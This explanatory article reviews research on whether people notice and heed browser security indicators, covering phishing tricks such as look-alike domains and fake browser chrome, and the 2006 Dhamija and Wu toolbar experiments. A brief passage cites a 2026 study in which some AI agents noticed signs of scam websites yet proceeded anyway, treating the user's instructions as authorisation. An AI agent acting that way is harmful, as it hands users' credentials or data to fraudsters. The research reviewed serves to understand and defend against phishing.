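# Do users notice and heed browser security indicators? What the experiments found, and which failures carry over to AI agents

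## What browsers tell users about a site, and how studies test it

Browser security indicators are signs that a web browser uses to tell people about the site they are visiting. The best known are the web address at the top of the window and the padlock that browsers long displayed beside it. Full-page warnings are also security indicators. Some banks added their own sign, a picture the customer had chosen in advance. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tested whether people notice, understand and act on these signs. In 2026, they showed similar signs to AI agents, programs that operate a browser on a person's behalf.

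Browser security indicators matter most when someone is lying about who runs a site. *Why Phishing Works* (Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, 2006) defines phishing as directing users to fraudulent websites. Typically, an email that appears to come from a bank links to a copy of the bank's login page, and the attacker receives any password typed there. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, counted 1,069,681 phishing sites between April and June 2026, and June was the busiest month in more than three years (*Phishing Activity Trends Report*, 2026).

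Copying a login page takes little skill, because every visitor's browser downloads its logos, layout and wording as files, and a thief can put the same files on another server. Apart from misspellings and similar slips, the page therefore offers little evidence of who made it. The address is better evidence for users who know how to read it.

### Domain names, HTTPS and certificates

The address paypal.com.example.net belongs to whoever registered example.net, even though it looks like PayPal's address with something added. A domain name runs from the specific to the general, so ownership depends on the right-hand end. Here, "net" is a suffix under which people register names, and "example" is the registered name. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) calls the two together the registrable domain and advises anyone making a security decision to look at it rather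 than at the full address. The domain's owner can put any labels in front of it, including "paypal" and "com", without anyone's permission.

Reading the last two words is not quite enough, because some suffixes have two parts. *Guidelines for URL Display*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, gives the example of bbc.co.uk, where the suffix is co.uk and the registrable domain has three parts. Browsers consult a list of such suffixes, but people have to know them. A hyphen does not divide a name, so paypal-account.com is a single registered name with no tie to paypal.com, and the only protection is to know which names the company uses. The site's owner can also write anything after the slash that follows the domain name, as in account-update.com/paypal.com/. Both fakes are examples from *The Line of Death* (2017), by the browser engineer Eric Lawrence.

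In a homograph attack, the attacker registers a domain name that resembles the real one, such as paypa1.com, with the digit 1 for the letter l. Some of these names use letters from other alphabets that look the same as Latin ones. Chrome displays suspicious names of this kind as a raw code beginning with "xn--". The code is meant only to remove the resemblance, and Chromium's developers don't expect users to decode it.

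Reading the domain name is useful only if the browser has reached the server that the name belongs to. Over HTTP, the unencrypted form of web connection, an attacker on the network can alter the page or substitute another one under the right address. HTTPS, the encrypted form, prevents this. The server first presents a certificate, a file in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that a cryptographic key belongs to a given domain name. The browser checks the authority's signature against a list of authorities it accepts, confirms that the server holds the matching secret key, and encrypts the traffic.

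For most sites, the certificate authority checks only that the applicant controls the domain. Let's Encrypt (2015), one such authority, explained that an ordinary certificate carries no information about a site's content or who runs it. A phisher who owns paypal-account.com can therefore get a valid certificate. The connection to that site will be private, so nobody along the way can read a user's password, but the phisher will still receive it.

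Both legitimate and dishonest sites have switched to HTTPS, so an indicator that marks encrypted connections now does little to tell them apart. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, put the share of page loads in Chrome that used HTTPS at 30 to 45% in 2015 and at 95 to 99% around 2020. By 2023 nearly all phishing sites used it too, according to a statement by Google's security team reported in Help Net Security's *Google Chrome will lose the "lock" icon for HTTPS-secured sites*. Google now marks unencrypted connections instead. Since October 2026, Chrome by default asks users for permission before it makes one, as DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*.

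### The line of death

The chrome of any browser, not just Google Chrome, is the part of the window that the browser itself draws, such as the address bar. Below it is the content area, where a website can display anything. Lawrence wrote in 2017 that he had recently heard people call the boundary between the two the "line of death". The idea is that users should be safe if they trust only what appears above the line, since a website can fake anything below it.

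A page controls every pixel below the line, so it can display a padlock, a permission prompt, or a notice that a message comes from a trusted sender. It can also draw an entire second browser window with the right address in its address bar, which Lawrence calls a picture-in-picture attack. Lawrence's *Security Surfaces* (2025) explains that even the bubble showing a link's destination is no evidence of where the link leads, because the bubble appears in a part of the window that an attacker can draw in, and a script can change the link's target at the moment of the click.

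The area above the line is more trustworthy, but the site still controls some of what appears there. It supplies the icon and title in its own tab, and it can make up both. The domain name is accurate over HTTPS, but an attacker chooses the name of their own site. Sometimes there is no line at all. A page in fullscreen mode covers the whole display, and Chrome on Android phones hides the address when the user scrolls down. Lawrence argued in 2017 that virtually no mobile operating system had any pixels a user could trust.

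Browsers do not point the line out to their users. Chromium's *Security Considerations for Browser UI* reports that, in the project's own research, people did not understand the concept well, and that an element's position mattered less than whether it looked familiar. Chromium's developers once listed the parts of Chrome's interface on which a person may base a security decision, but Lawrence says almost no one has ever seen the list.

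### Four ways to be fooled

When someone types a password into a fake site, at least four things could have gone wrong, and they need different remedies.

One failure is inattention, in which the user does not look at an indicator on the screen or does not register that one is missing. Missing indicators are especially easy to overlook. The version of Firefox that Dhamija and colleagues studied showed four indicators on an encrypted page and none on an unencrypted one, so a user had to notice that they were missing.

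Users misunderstand a security indicator when they see it but don't know what it means. For example, a customer might read www.ebay-members-security.com carefully and still wrongly conclude that eBay owns it.

People also disregard signs they have seen and understood. An employee who sees a certificate warning on a site that has worked every day for a year may well reason, often correctly, that the certificate has expired and the site is fine.

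In cases of indistinguishability, the genuine and the fake look identical, so the viewer is not at fault for failing to tell them apart. Windows 8 included a version of Internet Explorer that gave the whole screen to the website, and Lawrence recalls a security tester who built a visually perfect copy of PayPal for it. When the user made the gesture that should have brought up the browser's own controls, the page intercepted it and displayed fake ones.

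Some attacks that seem to belong in this last category are distinguishable from the real thing. Lawrence also describes a financial company whose information security department had passed round a screenshot of a picture-in-picture attack, but nobody there recognised it as one. He spotted it at once because the outer window had the transparent style of Windows Vista and the inner one the style of Windows XP. Since the difference was visible, the failure was one of attention or knowledge, though a forgivable one. What belongs in the category also depends on what a person can do besides look. Dhamija and colleagues note that a user can expose a drawn window by trying to move or resize it. Browser makers can also remove a case from the category. A domain name in identical-looking foreign letters is indistinguishable from the original until the browser displays the "xn--" code, which lets an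 attentive viewer at least see that something is odd.

All four failures look like the same wrong click to an observer. *Real world decision making logging into secure vs insecure websites* (2017) notes that in login experiments, a person who logs in to an insecure page may have missed the absence of the indicators, or may have decided to go ahead because the site had been safe before. The study proposes to learn more from mouse movements before the final click. Other researchers ask participants to think aloud. Researchers also rely heavily on the experiment's design, which can rule out some explanations in advance.

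### What a study's design can show

People open a browser to pay a bill or read the news, and security is often "a secondary goal", as Dhamija and colleagues put it. An experiment that asks people to pick out fake sites makes security the main task, so they give the address bar attention they would ordinarily give to the bill. The result measures how well people can spot fake sites when they try, but not how well they do it when they are busy with something else.

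Researchers call participants primed when they know, or can guess, that the study is about security. Dhamija and colleagues, who primed theirs, argue that such people probably do better than ordinary users, so a fake that fools them would likely fool ordinary users too. But if primed participants catch a fake, that does not show that anyone would catch it unprompted. Priming may also make people suspicious of genuine sites, which lowers any score that counts both trusting a fake and rejecting a genuine site as mistakes.

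To avoid priming participants, researchers give them a task that isn't about security. They must also decide whether participants role-play or use their own accounts. In role play, people log in as an invented customer with an invented password. This is safe and easy to standardise, but participants lose nothing by being careless, and *Real world decision making logging into secure vs insecure websites* lists the difficulty of recreating the experience of risk among the limits of such experiments. Using real accounts restores the risk, but there are ethical limits on what an experimenter may do with other people's passwords. The bank-website experiment described in *Security Indicators Are Largely Ignored* (2007) was designed to test how far role play changes behaviour.

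In a field study, a browser maker can change one element of the interface for a random sample of its users and compare their behaviour with that of other users. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues used this method in January 2019 to test the extended-validation indicator, a company name that browsers then displayed beside the address of sites with a more expensive, more thoroughly checked certificate. Chrome hid the name for 1% of the users of its standard release, and another 1% served as the control group. Each group contained millions of browser installations, and the study observed people's ordinary browsing instead of asking them to play customers in a laboratory.

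That realism limited what the researchers could learn about each person. They could count submitted forms and abandoned pages, but they acknowledge that they would have missed a user who grew wary and typed a throwaway password. The experiment also covered only one kind of attack, a perfect copy of a site that lacks only the certificate, which the researchers simulated by hiding the company name on genuine sites. It could not show what people do when the name is missing and the address is also obviously wrong.

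Field studies of warnings usually measure the clickthrough rate, the share of displayed warnings that users dismiss in order to continue. This measure suits active warnings, which interrupt users until they respond, but not passive ones, such as the words "Not secure" in the address bar, which require no response that could be counted. Chromium's *Security UX*, an old page from Chrome's security team, reports a clickthrough rate of nearly a fifth for full-screen warnings about malicious sites.

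This rate counts warnings rather than users, so one user who dismisses twenty warnings counts as much as twenty users who dismiss one each. It also doesn't show whether anyone read the text. According to Chromium, these warnings were rarely wrong, which would make most of the dismissals mistakes. For a warning that often appears on harmless sites, the same one-fifth dismissal rate could reflect good judgment.

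Some of the earliest evidence comes from *Users' conceptions of web security* (Friedman, Hurley and colleagues, 2002), a study based on two-hour interviews with 72 people: 24 from a rural community in Maine, 24 from a professional suburb in New Jersey and 24 from a high-technology community in California. The interviewees defined a secure connection and drew one. They then looked at four screenshots of a browser and judged, with reasons, whether each connection was secure. Many people in all three communities, including the high-technology one, judged wrongly.

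Ian G (2005), discussing the paper on a mailing list for Mozilla's developers, interpreted its results as a 40 to 50% failure rate in recognising an insecure connection. He thought the test somewhat unfair because static pictures give none of the feedback that comes from clicking through a site, and he expected people to do better in real use. In other ways the test was easier than real use, because the interviewers showed each person the screen and asked directly whether the connection was secure, and the interviewees had no other task to distract them and nothing to gain by going ahead. This rules out overriding and much of the inattention, leaving misunderstanding as the likeliest explanation. The drawings also suggest misunderstanding, since on Ian G's reading over half of the interviewees did not know that "secure" referred to protecting data as it crosses the network.

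## "Why Phishing Works": 22 people judge 20 websites

Friedman and colleagues had shown their interviewees still pictures of a browser. Dhamija and colleagues gave people a working browser and working copies of phishing sites, and asked them which sites were fake.

The researchers first examined about 200 phishing attacks from the Anti-Phishing Working Group's archive to find what each one relied on. They formed three hypotheses about why people fall for phishing. The first was lack of knowledge. Many people cannot read a domain name, for instance, or don't know that a padlock inside a page doesn't show that the site is secure. The second was visual deception, which can fool people who do know these things. The phisher might swap a letter for a similar-looking digit or put a picture of a window on the page. The third was bounded attention. People who know the signs and could spot the deception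 may still fall for it because they are busy with something else and don't look.

### The experiment

The 22 participants came from a university's recruiting service, half staff and half students. They were 18 to 56 years old, and 19 worked or studied in non-technical fields. Each received $15. Eighteen regularly used online banking or a similar service. They worked on an Apple laptop with Firefox 1.0.1, and only seven used Firefox as their main browser.

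Each participant saw a list of links labelled "Website 1", "Website 2" and so on. Seven led to genuine sites, nine to phishing sites chosen from about 200 that the researchers had collected in the summer of 2005, and three to fakes they had built using more advanced techniques. The collected phishing sites had working links and sub-pages, and the researchers changed the laptop's settings so that each site appeared under the address it had used in the real attack.

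Participants saw these 19 sites in random order. The 20th always came last and did not count towards the score. It had a self-signed certificate, one issued by the site's owner without a certificate authority, so Firefox displayed a warning. The researchers used this site to lead into an interview about certificates.

Participants were asked to imagine that they had clicked a link in an email to see whether the site was legitimate or a "spoof", so all of them were primed to look for spoofs. They could explore each site as they liked before giving a verdict and their reasons, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

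### Scores and strategies

Participants judged 11.6 of the 19 sites correctly on average, with scores from 6 to 18. Twelve of the sites were fake, so calling every site fake would have scored 12. Participants had some ability to tell the sites apart, since the per-site results work out to 53% correct verdicts on the fakes and 75% on the genuine sites. But their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. On the two most successful fakes, the people who were fooled were more confident than the few who weren't.

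Scores showed no significant relationship with sex, age, education or hours spent at a computer. One participant who used computers for 14 hours a week judged 18 sites correctly, and another who used them for 90 hours judged 7 correctly. With only 22 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship, and the researchers say a larger study is needed to settle the question.

What people looked at mattered more. From their behaviour and their answers, the researchers sorted them into five strategies, each of which added something to the one before:

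- Five people (23%) used only the content of the page, such as its logos, layout and working links.
- Eight (36%) also used the address bar, but noticed no sign of HTTPS.
- Two (9%) also looked for "https" in the address.
- Five (23%) also looked for the padlock in the browser chrome.
- Two (9%) also checked certificates.

The content-only participants had the five lowest scores: 6, 7, 7, 9 and 9. They did little better than someone who trusted every site, who would have scored 7. One said, "I never look at the letters and numbers up there." Another found a warning about phishing reassuring and asked why a phishing site would have one, according to *Security Skins*, Dhamija's slides about the research.

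The content-only group scored significantly lower than every other group except the one that looked for "https", which had only two people, too few to show much. The four groups that used the address bar did not differ significantly from one another, so the clearest gain in this test came from looking at the address at all.

The error rate across all 22 participants was 40%. The five (23%) who looked only at content were wrong 60% of the time, and the other 17 about a third of the time. The paper's abstract wrongly assigns the 40% to those five, saying that 23% of participants did not look at the browser's cues, "leading to incorrect choices 40% of the time". Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz, in *Real-World Phishing Experiments*, also attribute the 40% to users ignoring browser cues.

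### Which fakes worked

The table lists the 12 fake websites from most to least successful. A numeric address shows the server's IP address where the domain name would normally be.

| Imitated organisation | Trick | Participants fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of the West | Look-alike domain, bankofthevvest.com | 91% |
| PayPal | Imitation browser chrome | 81% |
| PayPal | Misleading domain, paypal-signin03.com | 59% |
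| PayPal | Numeric address | 59% |
| PayPal | Screenshot of the genuine page inside a fake one | 50% |
| Ameritrade | Misleading domain, ameritrading.net | 50% |
| Bank of America | Fake pop-up over the genuine homepage | 36% |
| Bank of the West | Numeric address, large request for personal data | 32% |
| US Bank | Numeric address, large request for personal data | 32% |
| eBay | Numeric address, large request for personal data | 32% |
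| Yahoo | Misleading domain, center.yahoo-security.net, large request for personal data | 23% |
| NCUA, a US regulator of credit unions | Numeric address, large request for personal data | 18% |

The most successful fake was an exact copy of Bank of the West's homepage at bankofthevvest.com, with two v's in place of the w. It fooled 20 of the 22 participants. Seventeen cited the page's content as a reason for their verdict. Many liked an animated bear and reloaded the page to watch it again. One argued that the bear would take a lot of effort to copy, though copying an animation takes no more effort than copying a logo.

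Some participants tried to check the fake site and were reassured. Six clicked on the logo of Verisign, a certificate authority, which opened a genuine Verisign page confirming the certificate of www.bankofthewest.com. Any site can link to that page. They would have had to compare the name on it with the name in the address bar, letter by letter, to discover the fraud. Another participant, a native speaker of Chinese, followed a link from the fake site to the real bank's Chinese site and decided that no fake could be so good.

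Three people relied mainly on the address. One of them had an account at Bank of the West and expert knowledge of security, and he used every indicator the browser offered, including certificates. He still accepted a fake version of the bank's site because "BOW/index.html" in the address matched his memory of the real one. That text comes after the domain name, so it was not evidence of who owned the site.

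It was still possible to tell the fake from the real site. The oldest participant, who had no security knowledge, spotted the double v. The only other person to reject the site noticed an outdated date on the page. The double v was especially hard to see because Firefox on a Mac left no gap between the two letters. *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks* (Jackson, Simon and colleagues, 2007) showed the same domain in a browser whose typeface did leave a gap, and fewer people fell for it.

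People who believe a site is genuine may still not type a password into it. According to Dhamija's slides, 91% of participants judged bankofthevvest.com genuine, but only 68% said they would give it data.

The PayPal page with imitation browser chrome fooled 18 people. It exploited XUL, the language Firefox's developers had used to write the browser's menus, buttons and address bar. Firefox would also draw XUL interface elements supplied by any website. *New possible scam method* (Smith, 2004) described a demonstration of the same technique, in which a script hid the real interface and replaced it with a copy made from Firefox's own interface file, with few changes. The copied address bar always read "https://www.paypal.com/", and double-clicking the copied padlock opened a false certificate window.

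Reading the address did not protect participants here, because the address bar was a picture drawn by the attacker. Smith pointed out that such a copy lacks the user's own bookmarks and toolbar arrangement, which might reveal the fake on the user's own computer. But participants were using the researchers' laptop, which didn't have their settings. To anyone who only looked, the page was about as hard to tell from the real one as a fake could be. Four people called it fake, though the paper does not explain why. Participants also called a quarter of the genuine sites fake, so these four may simply have been suspicious.

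A phishing page that displayed a screenshot of PayPal's genuine page was less effective, fooling half of the participants. The browser's real address bar presumably stayed visible, so people who read it could have noticed the wrong address.

Fake sites with numeric addresses generally fooled fewer people. Many participants who used the address bar did not know what the numbers were (one called them "those number thingies in front of the name"), but they became suspicious on seeing them. However, requests for personal data may have put people off more than the numbers did. Four of the five numeric fakes asked for a large amount of personal data. So did the Yahoo fake, which had an ordinary domain name and fooled only 23%. The one numeric fake that did not fooled 59%, as many as paypal-signin03.com.

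Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz compared numeric addresses with misleading domain names in a field experiment on eBay users who did not know they were being studied. The users received what looked like a buyer's question forwarded by eBay. The reply link led to eBay's real login page, but through an address that looked fraudulent. The researchers never saw a password, but they knew that anyone who replied had logged in. About 11% of users replied when the link used a misleading domain name and about 7% when it used a numeric address, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only 15% replied even with an ordinary eBay link, so these rates partly reflect people who never answer such questions and cannot be compared with the laboratory percentages.

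### Careful and careless participants

Dhamija and colleagues do not break down each site's results by strategy, but the totals limit how many of the 17 participants who used the address bar each fake could have fooled. Even if bankofthevvest.com fooled all five content-only participants, it must also have fooled at least 15 of the 17. By the same reasoning, the imitation chrome must have fooled at least 13. The last five fakes in the table fooled between four and seven people each, so none can have fooled more than seven of the 17.

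This fits the explanation in "Why Phishing Works" that less knowledgeable participants failed because they did not understand domain names or security indicators, while visual deception fooled more experienced ones. A phisher can fool someone who looks only at the page with a good copy and a modest request, but fooling someone who checks the address requires a forged address bar or a domain name that looks right at a glance.

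Checking the address could also lead people to reject genuine sites. Etrade, a stockbroker, ran its service for mobile users at etrade.everypath.com, and 77% of participants called it fake. Half rejected Capital One's login page at cib.ibanking-services.com. Both pages used HTTPS, but their designs were plain, so some people may have rejected them for their looks. Still, anyone who worked out that another company owned the domain had good reason to be suspicious. Bank One put its login form on an unencrypted homepage that included a picture of a padlock, and all 22 participants correctly accepted it.

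A larger study suggests that a mismatched domain name is itself a problem. In *Deceit and Deception*, Tsow and Jakobsson asked 398 students to rate screenshots from 1 ("certainly phishing") to 5 ("certainly not phishing"). AT&T's genuine credit card login page, at accountonline.com, averaged 2.76 despite its HTTPS connection and padlock. A fake Wells Fargo page at www-wellsfargo.com, without HTTPS, averaged 3.17. The AT&T page's rating rose to 3.25 when it appeared without the padlock at attuniversalcard.com, an unused address.

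The best scorer in the 2006 experiment judged 18 of the 19 sites correctly. He opened a second browser window, typed in each address by hand and compared the result with the site in front of him, sometimes using a search engine to find the organisation first. He had done this in everyday life ever since a PayPal phishing attack on a member of his family. Another participant typed her username and password into some sites to find out whether she had an account there. She thought passwords were harmless to give out, and she judged 7 sites correctly.

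### The certificate warning

At the last site, Firefox interrupted participants with a warning that it could not verify the site's certificate. Fifteen of the 22 immediately clicked "OK" without reading it. According to Dhamija's slides, three of the others read the warning and accepted, two declined, and two examined the certificate. Afterwards, only one person could explain his choice. Eighteen said they did not know what the warning was about, and three gave wrong explanations, including one who said it was about cookies.

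Nobody could miss this active warning, but most people dismissed it without finding out what it said, so very few of these clicks can have been deliberate overrides. But the set-up encouraged people to accept the certificate, because Firefox had preselected the option to accept it for the session, and participants who had just judged 19 websites had to get past the warning to see the 20th. A self-signed certificate also does not prove fraud, so accepting one on a laboratory's laptop was a less serious mistake than accepting one at a bank.

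### What the 23% measures

The experiment supports the hypotheses about knowledge and visual deception, but it did not test bounded attention. The paper says that the design "precludes testing for lack of attention", because the researchers had asked participants to focus on security. People often take the study as evidence that users do not pay attention anyway. Dhamija encouraged this reading in a 2006 interview with Federico Biancuzzi, excerpted in *To combat phishing, change browser design philosophy*, by giving the 23% as the share for whom "the indicators are ignored".

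The 23% is better understood as a finding about habits and knowledge. Those five people had no other task and no reason to hurry, and they were looking for fakes. They still did not check the address bar, because they never looked at it and did not know what it was for. In ordinary browsing, many of the other 17 might not look at it either. The study did not measure this, so the 23% does not estimate how often people overlook the address bar when they are busy.

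Even under these conditions, 17 participants did not notice that Firefox turned the address bar yellow on encrypted pages, including three who used Firefox regularly. People have little reason to notice a colour that means nothing to them, so this may not have been simple inattention. One Firefox user who did see the yellow thought it was part of the website's design.

One fake site, bankofthevvest.com, fooled 90% of the participants. The average fake fooled 47%, and that average depends heavily on which fakes the researchers chose or built. *You've Been Warned*, a later paper about phishing warnings, reports the 90% as the result for phishing websites in general. The 2006 paper's wording makes this misreading easy, because its main findings include the statement that "good phishing websites" fooled 90% of participants.

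With so few participants, all of these percentages are imprecise. Five people out of 22 is compatible with a true share from about 10% to more than 40%. That range assumes a random sample, but the participants were volunteers from one university.

The numbered links also took away context that people normally have. A phishing email names a bank, and the recipient knows whether they are a customer and perhaps what the bank's web address should be. In this experiment, participants learned which organisation a site claimed to represent only when it opened, and they might never have visited the real site. That may have made the fakes harder to catch, while the instruction to look for them made it easier. We can't tell from the results which effect was larger.

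General suspicion may also raise scores on any test of this kind, including this one, which had 12 fakes and 7 genuine sites. In *Phishing IQ Tests Measure Fear, Not Ability* (2007), Anandpara, Dingman and colleagues gave 40 people questions from existing phishing quizzes and varied the share of fakes from 25% to 100%. The number of pages people called fake was unrelated to the number that were fake. After some anti-phishing education, people called more pages fake, again regardless of how many were.

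Suspicion alone cannot explain why one fake site fooled 20 people and another only four, so the ranking of the tricks is more informative than the overall score. Some evidence from email suggests that such rankings also hold outside the laboratory. Hakim and colleagues (2020) found that phishing emails that had worked better in the real world also deceived more people in a rating task.

The two highest figures in the table, though, depended on a 2005 browser that displayed v's close together and rendered XUL from untrusted websites. Newer browsers did not obviously make people better at the task overall. *Why phishing still works* (Alsharnouby, Alaca and Chiasson, 2015) reported a similar test with different sites, in which participants caught 53% of the fakes, the same share as in 2006.

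## Security toolbars: correct signals that people explained away

Dhamija and colleagues did not test bounded attention. *Do Security Toolbars Actually Prevent Phishing Attacks?*, a paper by Min Wu, Robert Miller and Simson Garfinkel also from 2006, describes an experiment that gave subjects a job besides looking for fakes. The subjects worked through a pile of email in a browser with an extra toolbar that displayed accurate security information about each site.

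Several companies and research groups offered security toolbars, which were meant to put information in the browser chrome, out of a phisher's reach. Wu and Miller (2005), in *Fighting Phishing at the User Interface*, predicted that the toolbars would fail anyway. Users might not notice a display outside their focus of attention, or might not care about it while they had a job to finish. They might also not understand or believe it. Wu and Miller thought disbelief likely because genuine websites often behave oddly and spam filters are known for false alarms.

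### Three toolbars and an assistant's inbox

The researchers simulated three toolbars, each modelled on a type already in use:

- The neutral-information toolbar displayed facts such as the site's domain name and when someone had registered it. Users had to draw their own conclusions.
- The HTTPS-verification toolbar identified the site and its certificate authority on encrypted pages, and displayed a general warning on all others.
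- The system-decision toolbar gave a verdict as a red, yellow or green light. On an attack site, the light was red and a message called the site potentially fraudulent.

The researchers configured all three toolbars to distinguish good sites from bad ones, so the signals could have helped users tell the attacks from the real sites. But some signals were harder to use than others, because users had to know how to interpret a registration date but had to do little more than believe a red light.

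Thirty subjects, ten per toolbar, played the personal assistant of a fictional John Smith. The researchers had opened accounts in Smith's name at real e-commerce sites. They gave each subject Smith's passwords and instructions to protect them, along with 20 emails to handle. Most of the emails were requests to follow a link and do something on a website.

Five of the 20 were attacks. Four asked the assistant to log in to a shopping site and change John's wish list. One used a look-alike address, one a numeric address, and one the address of an unrelated company whose server the attacker had supposedly hijacked. The fourth put a pop-up window over the genuine site. The fifth imitated a PayPal security alert and asked for card and bank details as well as a password.

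The fake pages were perfect copies because the main part of the window always displayed the real website. To simulate an attack, the researchers changed only the address and the other indicators around the page. Subjects therefore had no misspellings or broken images to go by, and inspecting the page could only reassure them. A real attacker could achieve the same effect by relaying pages between the victim and the real site.

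### What a printed tutorial did

In a pilot, the researchers gave some subjects a printed tutorial about the toolbar before they started. Only 1 of 15 attacks on these subjects succeeded. Without the tutorial, 17 of 18 succeeded.

The pilot was small and each person faced several attacks, so neither figure is precise, but the gap between them is too wide to be due to chance. Without an explanation, the toolbar evidently had almost no effect. The tutorial explained what the toolbar meant but also primed the subjects, and the pilot's results can't be used to separate these two effects.

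For the main study, the researchers built the tutorial into the scenario. About halfway through the inbox, the assistant received an email explaining the toolbar, as an employee might about new software.

### How often the attacks worked

The spoof rate is the share of attacks that obtained a password or other sensitive information without making the subject suspicious. *Users are not dependable*, Wu's summary of a talk about the research, gives a rate of 34% across all five attacks. For the four wish-list attacks, the rate was 45% with the neutral-information toolbar, 38% with the HTTPS-verification toolbar and 33% with the system-decision toolbar.

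These differences were not statistically significant, and with ten people per toolbar, only a very large difference would have reached significance. The third figure is still striking because the system-decision toolbar left users so little to interpret. Seven of its ten users fell for at least one wish-list attack.

The PayPal attack fooled only 17% of subjects, but little of this was due to the toolbars. Some people had received similar emails in real life and recognised the message before they reached the site. The attack also asked for far more than a password, and large requests for personal data seem to have put people off in Dhamija and colleagues' experiment too.

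The tutorial email did not solve the problem. According to *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues, 2007), many participants in the experiment ignored the toolbars when a page looked convincing, even when asked to focus on them. The main study had no group without a toolbar, so it is harder to say how much protection the toolbars gave. A follow-up study with new subjects tested the browser's ordinary indicators and a pop-up warning that blocked the page. The warning worked far better than the passive displays.

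### Reasons for continuing

Twenty of the 30 subjects fell for at least one wish-list attack, and the researchers interviewed them about why. Many gave more than one reason:

| Reason | Subjects, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The page looked professional or familiar | 17 |
| An innocent explanation for a suspicious sign | 12 |
| Concentrating on John's requests | 9 |
| Did not notice the toolbar during some attacks | 5 |
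| Tested the site's links and found that they worked | 1 |

The five who did not notice the toolbar were clearly inattentive. Some of the nine who were concentrating on their work were probably inattentive too. But three of those nine clearly overrode the warnings, since they said they had noticed them and had taken a risk to get the job done.

The 12 subjects with innocent explanations noticed that something was wrong but found a harmless cause for it. One saw a foreign location in the toolbar and decided that Yahoo must have a branch in Brazil. Another thought that an address ending in zaga-zaga.us must belong to a contractor working for Travelocity, the travel site that the page imitated. A third compared the fraud warning to a spam filter that flags harmless messages.

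These people had looked at the toolbar, so making it more prominent might not have helped them. They didn't consider that a criminal might be behind the oddity. Wash's *How Experts Detect Phishing Scam Emails* describes how experts get this step right. Experts also begin by noticing small things that seem off about an email, without yet suspecting anything. As these accumulate, they feel the need for another explanation of the message, until some feature, usually a link, makes them think of phishing. They then become suspicious and look for technical proof. Wu, Miller and Garfinkel's subjects also noticed a discrepancy and looked for an explanation, but they settled on one other than phishing.

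This helps explain a puzzling remark in Wu's summary, that none of the users who were tricked "even had their suspicions raised". According to the same summary, some users did not believe the indicator and blamed system bugs or poorly designed websites. Someone who notices the indicator but finds a satisfactory explanation for it no longer feels suspicious. The remark is a weaker fit for the three users who knowingly took a risk.

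One subject took www.ssl-yahoo.com for a part of Yahoo, like mail.yahoo.com. This was a misunderstanding rather than a case of overriding the warning, and a lesson about the registrable domain would have corrected it. The spam-filter comparison is a better example of overriding, because that subject knew what the warning meant and judged it to be a false alarm. The interviews do not allow an exact division between the two, but they show that overriding occurred with a warning that was visible and correct.

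The subjects' explanations were reasonable. The contractor theory was wrong about zaga-zaga.us, but it would have been right about Capital One's real login page, which was hosted on another company's domain in Dhamija and colleagues' experiment. People who use the web learn that odd addresses and mistaken warnings are usually harmless. The toolbars in this study were right every time, but subjects had formed their expectations using software that sometimes made mistakes.

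Pressure to finish the task is a separate problem, and it affects AI agents as well as people. In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that some agents acknowledged suspicious conditions on scam websites but proceeded anyway, sometimes treating the user's instructions as authorisation.

### A browser made of web pages

The subjects used an imitation of Internet Explorer, which the researchers built from HTML frames and ran full screen so that they could control every indicator. One frame displayed the website, and others displayed the address bar, the status bar and the security toolbar.

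The imitation browser does not undermine the results about the toolbars. Subjects used the window as their browser, and its indicators correctly showed which simulated sites were good and which were bad. Someone who ignored a simulated red light therefore had the same information as someone who ignores a real one. The imitation may have made some people take the toolbar less seriously, as part of the laboratory's equipment, but we can't check this without a comparison group that used a real browser.

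The set-up shows that a web page can imitate a browser well enough for people to work in it, but not how many people would accept the imitation on their own computers. The subjects were using a machine that someone else had prepared, nobody had asked them to check whether the browser was real, and they could have blamed anything odd on the laboratory.

Security toolbars also depend on the user looking at the real toolbar. Wu's summary says that attackers find it hard to fake the information inside the toolbar, which is true of a toolbar drawn by the user's own software. But a picture-in-picture attack can include a fake toolbar with a green light. Even a user who checked it conscientiously would then get the wrong answer, without having explained away any warning.

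### How far role play affected the results

The spoof rates may be too high because the subjects were using John Smith's passwords, which protected nothing of their own. Schechter and colleagues later found that people playing a role behaved less securely than people using their own bank accounts. In an eye-tracking study by Whalen and Inkpen, participants said they had taken no care to protect information because it was not theirs.

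Experiments also pressure people to carry on. Patrick (2007) made this criticism of Schechter and colleagues' work in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, arguing that participants want to complete their tasks and please the researchers, so a person who refuses to log in may feel that they have failed. The criticism applies here too, particularly to the nine participants who said they were concentrating on John's requests. The scenario may have added to the pressure by giving participants an employer as well as an experimenter. But real assistants have employers too, so a realistic test should include some of that pressure.

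Other features of the study probably made subjects more careful than usual. The researchers had told them to protect the passwords, a quarter of the emails were attacks, and one email explained the toolbar. The researchers recruited on a college campus, and most subjects were students, who may have been better than the general public at reading addresses. These influences bias the result in opposite directions by unknown amounts, so 34% is not an estimate of how often such attacks succeed in ordinary life.

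The evidence that people explain warnings away depends less on the exact rate. Subjects who did not care about John's money would not have needed an explanation about Brazil. However, this evidence is weaker because subjects gave their reasons afterwards, when an interviewer asked. Some may have paid the signal little attention at the time and thought of the explanation only during the interview.

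### Making the signal part of the task

Wu's 2006 doctoral thesis, *Fighting phishing at the user interface*, concludes that toolbars require constant attention and enough expertise to interpret them correctly every time, and that normal users have neither. The alternative was to build the check into something the user already had to do.

The group tried this in a separate study of people who used a mobile phone to log in to websites on a public computer. Each login attempt had a random name, which appeared in the browser and on the phone. Users were supposed to compare the two names and approve the login on the phone. When a simulated attacker sent a different name to the phone, users approved it 30% of the time without checking the browser.

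The researchers then replaced the approval button with a short list of names, from which users had to choose the one in their browser. The spoof rate dropped to zero. An attacker could send a list too, but it was very unlikely to contain the right name, so users who assumed that the mismatch was a bug could no longer approve the attacker's login.

Web Wallet applied a similar principle to phishing. Users entered their passwords and other sensitive information in a browser sidebar, so that the software could compare the site they intended to reach with the one they were on. If the two differed, it suggested a safe route to the intended site. That would have suited the subjects who took risks because they saw no other way to finish the task.

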